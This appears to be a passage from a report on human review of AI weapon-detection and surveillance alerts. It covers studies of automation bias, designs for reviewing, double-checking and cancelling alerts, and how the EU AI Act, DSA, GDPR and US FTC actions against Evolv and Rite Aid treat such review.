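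The record can't show how many errors remain. The state later withdrew some of the 114,000 fines, but the audit doesn't give the number of these, or of the real offences that the company's reviewers rejected. Only one report in 20 was worth passing on, and the experiments with rare targets suggest that reviewers reject some real offences when real offences are that rare.

Seat belt reviewers work from a still photograph and don't have to decide within seconds. A driver who disputes the fine can go to court, and a mistake costs money. A guard responding to a gun alert has none of these advantages. The Queensland figures still help estimate how much labor such checks require. *DreamRealm* (2026) paid professional annotators to judge whether written answers fitted edited images, and each annotator judged 500 an hour, or one every seven seconds. At that speed, 2.7 million checks would take 5,400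 hours, about a year's work for three people.

### Looking at the picture first

Having reviewers record what they see in the frame before they read a written description might keep the description from swaying them. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its actual accuracy in four steps from 90% to zero. Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

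Answering first didn't help. In the last ten trials, when the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for the others. Afterwards, only one participant in eight said without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found something similar in a simulated drone mission. Their 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

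Neither task is much like alarm review. Heart sounds aren't images, and the drone participants couldn't look at the marks again, whereas a guard can replay the clip. But in both experiments, people's first answers were better than the ones they gave when invited to reconsider after getting an unreliable machine's output.

A better design would keep the reviewer's first answer. If a reviewer sees no gun in the frame and the alert reports one, the software should send the frame to another person instead of asking the same reviewer to reconsider. This would lose some useful corrections where a system is usually right, but few where its alerts are wrong 99% of the time.

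*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then studying the cases in which someone changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. An operator who recorded and studied alerts this way would soon know whether the system's descriptions were helping reviewers.

In *Who Goes First?*, a radiology study, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people spent no longer on the task when they made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer than when they saw the answer first.

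### A second reviewer

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether two inspectors are better than one. Participants searched blurred, noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks found 71% between them, slightly more than expected from combining the results of two people working alone. They also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, 3 per 320 images instead of 1.6.

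In another version, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while those who went first spent 8.9. When the marks stopped appearing near the end, pairs still found 67% of the targets. But every mark Cymek showed was correct, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a second inspector would have removed a wrong one. Given the mammography results, it seems safer to keep the second reviewer unaware of the first one's decision.

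In Queensland, the revenue office issued no fine in about one in six of the cases a person had already approved, so a second look changed the outcome there too.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts show a real gun. Each reviewer rejects 80% of the false alerts, roughly as in the face experiment at its strict setting, and 30% of the real ones, as in the search experiment with rare targets. The table combines these rates from different tasks and assumes the reviewers' errors are independent.

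| Review | False alerts passed on | Real guns rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 1,980 | 30 |
| Two, and either can pass an alert on | 3,564 | 9 |
| Two, and both must agree to pass it on | 396 | 51 |

Baltimore County's system matches the last row of the table, since Omnilert's staff and then the school system's staff must confirm an alert before anyone is supposed to call the police. Of the arrangements in the table, this one is the least likely to send police to a student holding a bag of chips, but the most likely to miss a gun. In practice, the reviewers' errors will overlap because both look at the same misleading picture, so a second reviewer would change the numbers less than the table suggests.

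### Time per alert

In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, people took 12 to 13 seconds to check a sentence. At 13 seconds each, the 860 false alarms a day in the earlier weapon example would take about three hours of uninterrupted work. One person could do that much checking in a day, but the alerts would arrive at all hours, so the site would need somebody available around the clock.

A minimum viewing time may not be much of a safeguard. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was mixing in short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

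A maximum time is probably worse, since the hardest errors tend to take longest to find. Reviewers also speed up even when there is no time limit. In Cymek's first experiment, participants went from 8.8 seconds per image to 6.9 over about an hour, though the number of targets they found didn't fall significantly.

### Planted alerts

Airports already test their screeners on the job. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance.

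Planting test cases isn't a substitute for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve cancer detection over double screening.

Alert reviewers could also receive planted negatives, which are frames known to contain no gun but presented as alerts. Reviewers who see the frame before the description still know that the software flagged it, and planted negatives would give them a reason not to treat the flag itself as evidence. Reviewers' responses to these frames would also show how readily each person agrees with the software. By the 3/*n* rule, a reviewer who correctly rejects 300 out of 300 probably accepts fewer than 1% of such frames.

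The right mix of planted alerts depends on how often the system's own alerts are correct. If most are correct, reviewers need planted false alerts to stay critical. If nearly all are false, adding more would only make real guns a smaller share of what reviewers see, so reviewers need staged clips with replica weapons instead. When a reviewer confirms a planted alert, the software must keep it from reaching a school or the police, and the operator should test this safeguard more carefully than anything else in the scheme.

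### Cancelling an alert

Experiments on reviewers end when the reviewer answers, so they don't show what happens after a correct rejection. The best evidence on that is Kenwood, where the principal overlooked the cancellation.

The simplest protection is to send alerts only to the reviewers until they have decided, so that fewer alerts need to be cancelled and nobody else can act on an outdated version. A first look can take seconds, so the others would lose little time.

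If reviewers reject an alert that has already gone out, the cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, including the police, and each recipient should have to confirm it. A drill would show how long this takes. If the last confirmation arrives after 15 minutes, someone may have acted on the false alert in the meantime, even if the reviewers rejected it quickly.

A cancellation should also be reversible. Reviewers sometimes reject real events when such events are rare, so a new report from a camera or a witness should reopen the alert at once, with the earlier pictures attached.

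### When the gun is real

The strongest objection to human review is that it delays the response to a real gunman. A 12-second check adds 12 seconds, and a second reviewer checking after the first would double that. Having both reviewers look at the same time avoids the extra delay.

Missed guns are a more serious problem than the seconds that review adds. In the right-hand column of the table, a single reviewer rejects 30 real guns, and each goes without a response until somebody else notices it. Deciding faster does not prevent these misses.

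A graded response can reduce both problems because it gives reviewers an option between an armed response and nothing. In the example with two reviewers, both would confirm 49 of the real guns and 396 false alerts, which would go straight to the police with the picture. They would disagree about 42 real guns and 3,168 false alerts. Those could get the milder response suggested for Oviedo, in which the school locks its doors while a third person checks the clip. Both would reject the remaining nine real guns, so a graded response wouldn't help with those.

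Reviewers could also say when they are unsure. Edakoth and colleagues let people answer on a seven-point scale, from certain the faces were different to certain they were the same, with "I am not sure" in the middle. A "not sure" button would have given ZeroEyes' analysts an alternative to reporting the clarinet to the police as a rifle.

Frequent lockdowns can cause alarm fatigue, so even this milder response should wait until a reviewer has taken a quick look at the image. It is unknown whether police officers would approach a teenager differently if they were told the sighting was unconfirmed. Schools and police could test this in a joint drill by giving some officers the picture and the reviewers' doubts, and others only a report of a person with a gun.

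## What the law requires of human review

Omnilert and ZeroEyes have people check their software's alerts as part of their service. The law does not always require such a check. In the EU, the duty depends mainly on a system's purpose, so a system can cause serious harm through false reports and still fall outside the rules. In the United States, federal regulators have mostly acted on what companies say about their products.

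### Which uses count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its provider (usually the company that develops it) intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page reproduces. No entry mentions weapons or ordinary video surveillance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the list to specific products. The table combines the guidelines' examples with the annex's wording.

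| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detecting weapons or suspicious parcels for the police | No |
| Detecting a posture that suggests someone is holding a weapon | No |
| Catching drivers who use a phone | No |
| Watching school corridors for bullying or other bad behavior | No |
| Watching an exam for forbidden materials or devices | Yes |
| Deciding when or where to send emergency services | Yes |
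| Detecting people for border control | Yes |
| Monitoring and evaluating workers' behavior | Yes |

The Act's high-risk classification has some odd results. It includes a model that reports a nonexistent phone in a student's hand during an exam, but not one that reports a nonexistent gun in the same hand in the corridor. Similarly, the Act's oversight rules cover a model that reports a nonexistent person at a border fence, but not one that does so in a car park.

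Systems like the one Wu and colleagues built to report safety violations in a mine would probably be high-risk in the EU, because they monitor and evaluate workers. Inspection systems are harder to classify. The annex covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a system that checks for fire extinguishers at a gas plant might be high-risk. A 2026 amendment excludes systems that companies use only for quality control, such as those that check for scratched parts, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

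A gun detector could still be high-risk if it helps dispatch police. According to the European Commission, a system is on the high-risk list if its provider specifically intends it for deciding when or where to send responders, but not if it only alerts people to an emergency. One of the Commission's examples, a wildfire system that recommends how to allocate crews, counts as high-risk even though staff make the final decision. A gun detector that recommends which entrance a dispatcher should send officers to would probably count too.

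Companies have some control over how their systems are classified, since classification depends on the purpose they declare. The draft limits this control in two ways. Linked AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person count as one system, so a company can't avoid the classification by selling the detector and the dispatch software as separate modules. Adding a human reviewer also doesn't take a system off the list.

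All of this could change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) notes that the draft is not binding and that the final version is targeted for the end of 2026. Courts could also read the annex differently.

### What the Act demands of providers and users

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

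Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check each report before anyone acts on it, and it sets no minimum share of false reports that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because warnings about AI errors helped only a little in the experiment described earlier.

The effect of a human review requirement depends heavily on how regulators test for compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A reviewer who has attended a training session might pass a checklist but still accept most false alerts. Planting false alerts would reveal this problem and cost far less than a full experiment.

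The organizations that use a system, which the Act calls deployers, have duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the input data they control is relevant and representative
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell workers before using a system on them
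- suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

The duty on input data could matter when a site blurs faces or moves a camera, because both change the model's input and both affected false alarms in the studies and trials described earlier. If the system records reviewers' decisions, an investigator could use the logs to count the alerts they rejected.

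None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

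Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing the vision-language model inside a monitoring product would count as a significant change. It should, because error rates differ so much between models.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", taking into account the people on whom they use the system. A European school that bought a gun detector would have to take some steps to prepare the staff who handle its alerts. The 2026 amendment specifies that providers and deployers need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge, so a short course might be enough.

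### Two people for a face, none for a gun

The strictest review rule in the Act, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

A gun detector doesn't identify anyone, so this rule wouldn't apply to it even if the detector were high-risk for another reason, such as dispatching police.

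According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because an incorrect match has significant consequences. The two people may work for the same organization, and one of them may be the system's operator.

There is a reasonable case for treating faces differently. A false match casts suspicion on a named person, who may be arrested days later and far from the camera. Similar faces are also hard to tell apart, as volunteers found in the study by Edakoth and colleagues. A false report of an object is often easier to disprove, since someone can check the image or the scene. But the reason the preamble gives, the consequences of an error, applies at least as much to a gun alert like the one at Kenwood.

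Extending the two-person rule to guns would risk rejecting real ones, though, because both people must confirm a match. That arrangement rejected the most real guns in the earlier made-up example. Missing a gun may also do more harm than missing a face match, since it may leave a school without warning of an attack rather than let a suspect walk past.

The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate. So the Act doesn't guarantee two reviewers before an armed response, even for faces.

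### Appeals to a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove a post or suspend an account without human involvement. The platform must give the user its reasons and say whether it used automated means to decide. Users then have at least six months to complain for free. Under Article 20, appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

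This is the clearest requirement for human review in any of these laws, but it applies only after the harm has begun. A shop that sells through Instagram may lose days of income before anyone reads its complaint. The wording also leaves room for software to recommend an answer that a moderator approves within seconds. That moderator would be exposed to automation bias from both the original decision and the recommendation.

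A user who loses the appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It sets no maximum error rate, and the figures published so far are hard to compare. The article also does not require separate figures for images, so a platform can comply without disclosing how often its software reports objects that aren't there.

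### When a human check is only nominal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring review before a decision takes effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the first two, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

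Adding a person who approves everything doesn't avoid the rule. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

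Wrongly suspending an account over an image could fall under Article 22 if the user depends on the account. The San Francisco father's losses would probably be significant enough. His case would still have been hard to win in Europe on this ground, because a Google employee had looked at the picture, and the reviewer's lack of medical context doesn't by itself make the review nominal.

A gun alert fits the article less well, because an officer decides whether to search someone. But the EU's Court of Justice has read "decision" broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lawyer could argue the same of an alert that security staff almost always act on. The argument would need some adjustment for police, who fall under a separate directive with a similar rule. It is uncertain how a court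 would treat a camera alert.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. If a camera system records that an identifiable worker was carrying a knife when the object was a phone, the worker can ask for a correction. If the system records a person who wasn't there, nobody can ask for a correction, because the data isn't about anyone.

### Evolv and Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It has used this ban against two companies whose security systems flagged innocent people or harmless objects, though neither case involved a vision-language model.

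Evolv sells walk-through weapon scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanners use electromagnetic fields, so their errors aren't visual. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people without weapons set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 students would have had to search about 500 every morning.

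A second charge concerned testing. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv advertised a sports-security center's report as fully independent. According to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings. Buyers of gun detectors should therefore ask who designed a test and who could edit the results.

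The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, false alarm rates and test results, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. It sets no maximum false alarm rate and doesn't require anyone to review an alarm.

The remedy also applies only to the future, so the order provides nothing for a student whom staff searched over a water bottle. Ferguson supported the right to cancel but thought it was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't use this legal route to recover money for past violations.

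The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, because it concerned how a company used a system. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused customers because of them. These were identity errors, but the complaint also describes what the agency considers careless use of an alert system:

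- Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy or ask its suppliers whether they had.
- It had no procedure for tracking the rate of false matches or what employees did about them.
- It allowed low-quality images, which made false matches more likely.
- It didn't adequately train staff or tell them that matches could be wrong. When a later system let them report a "bad match", it didn't make sure that they did.

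The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The company must have safeguards for other automated biometric security systems, and must stop using a system if it can't control the risks. It must also tell customers when it acts against them because of such a system's output, investigate complaints, and answer them in writing.

These terms apply only to Rite Aid's use of biometric systems. But the charge, that a company unfairly harmed people by acting on alerts it had never tested, doesn't depend on facial recognition. A shop whose guards searched customers because a model kept reporting hidden bottles might face the same charge. The FTC generally has no jurisdiction over public school districts, however.

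### State and school rules

State rules written specifically for AI weapon detection seem to be rare. In 2025 the Maryland General Assembly passed *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools*, but the law only directs the state's school safety center to study how best to detect weapons and how to report them rapidly to the police. Its statement of purpose doesn't mention checking a report first or withdrawing a false one, the steps that went wrong at Kenwood.

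Baltimore County's two-stage review is therefore the district's own arrangement. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is seeking a court order for the students that could make part of the review compulsory. The order would bind only the county and its schools, although other districts would probably take note.

Purchasing rules may be a faster route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that schools are using opaque, insufficiently tested tools, and that states and the US Department of Education already have the authority to impose conditions. For example, a state that helps pay for gun detectors could require sellers to disclose how many alerts reviewers rejected and to count every report of a nonexistent gun as a false alarm.

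### Three false reports under these rules

| False report | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A school camera reports a gun | No review required, unless the system is meant to decide on dispatch | No specific federal review rule; the FTC can act on the seller's accuracy claims |
| A home camera reports a person in an empty room | No review required | The FTC can act on accuracy claims |
| A platform suspends an account over a harmless image | Staff must supervise the appeal; GDPR may require more | No general right to human review; the FTC can act on misleading claims |

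The rules address the harm least well in *the school gun alert*. The Constitution limits police searches, so a student can sue after an unreasonable one, but that gives no protection beforehand. A law requiring human review wouldn't have helped at Kenwood, because reviewers had already rejected the alert. Article 14 comes closer to the problem because it requires an interface that lets people override and reverse the system's output. If it applied, a regulator could ask whether a cancellation that the principal could easily overlook met that standard.

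Home cameras are almost unregulated. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties under the AI Act, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That seems right for most false descriptions, because the owner can usually check the clip. The lack of regulation matters more if an owner forwards a false description to the police, or if a company offers to do so automatically. Such a service might count as a dispatch system in the EU. In the United States, the FTC could ask Wyze to support its statement that the descriptions are usually accurate, but the agency would have little to examine if a company made no accuracy claims.

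*The suspended account* shows that the right to human review depends on where the user lives. A user in Lyon has a legal right to have a person consider the appeal, while a user in Houston with the same photograph and the same platform may not. The user in Lyon can still lose, because the platform's staff may repeat the original mistake.

### Should the duties be stricter?

The people these systems monitor can't protect themselves by choosing a better product. A student doesn't choose the school's gun detector and can't find out its false-positive rate. Market pressure is also weak, because the district pays for the system while students bear much of the harm from a false alert. The main gun-detection companies already employ reviewers, so a legal requirement for human review would add little to their costs.

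The best argument against a review requirement is that it could delay or block a correct alert. A rule that made reviewers too cautious might, for example, have caused them to miss some of the six real firearms in the district that Carder mentions. A law that requires a reviewer but doesn't require anyone to measure what the reviewer catches could also create false comfort, because a school's system could comply with the law and still send the police to students holding snacks.

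The European Commission also wants a short list to avoid unnecessary burdens on the many systems that pose little risk. This reason is convincing for a camera that counts pallets, but much less so for gun alerts. The draft places gun alerts outside the law-enforcement category because that category mainly covers AI that assesses people or can materially influence decisions. An alert that brings armed officers to a particular student has clearly influenced a decision, even if the software analyzed only the object in the student's hand.

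Lawmakers could avoid much of this conflict with narrower duties. They could require operators to log every alert and its outcome, publish the number of false alerts, and send each cancellation to everyone who received the alert, including the dispatcher. These duties wouldn't delay the response to a real gun, and they would have addressed the failure at Kenwood more directly than adding another reviewer. They wouldn't have prevented the Oviedo lockdown, because nobody cancelled that alert in time.
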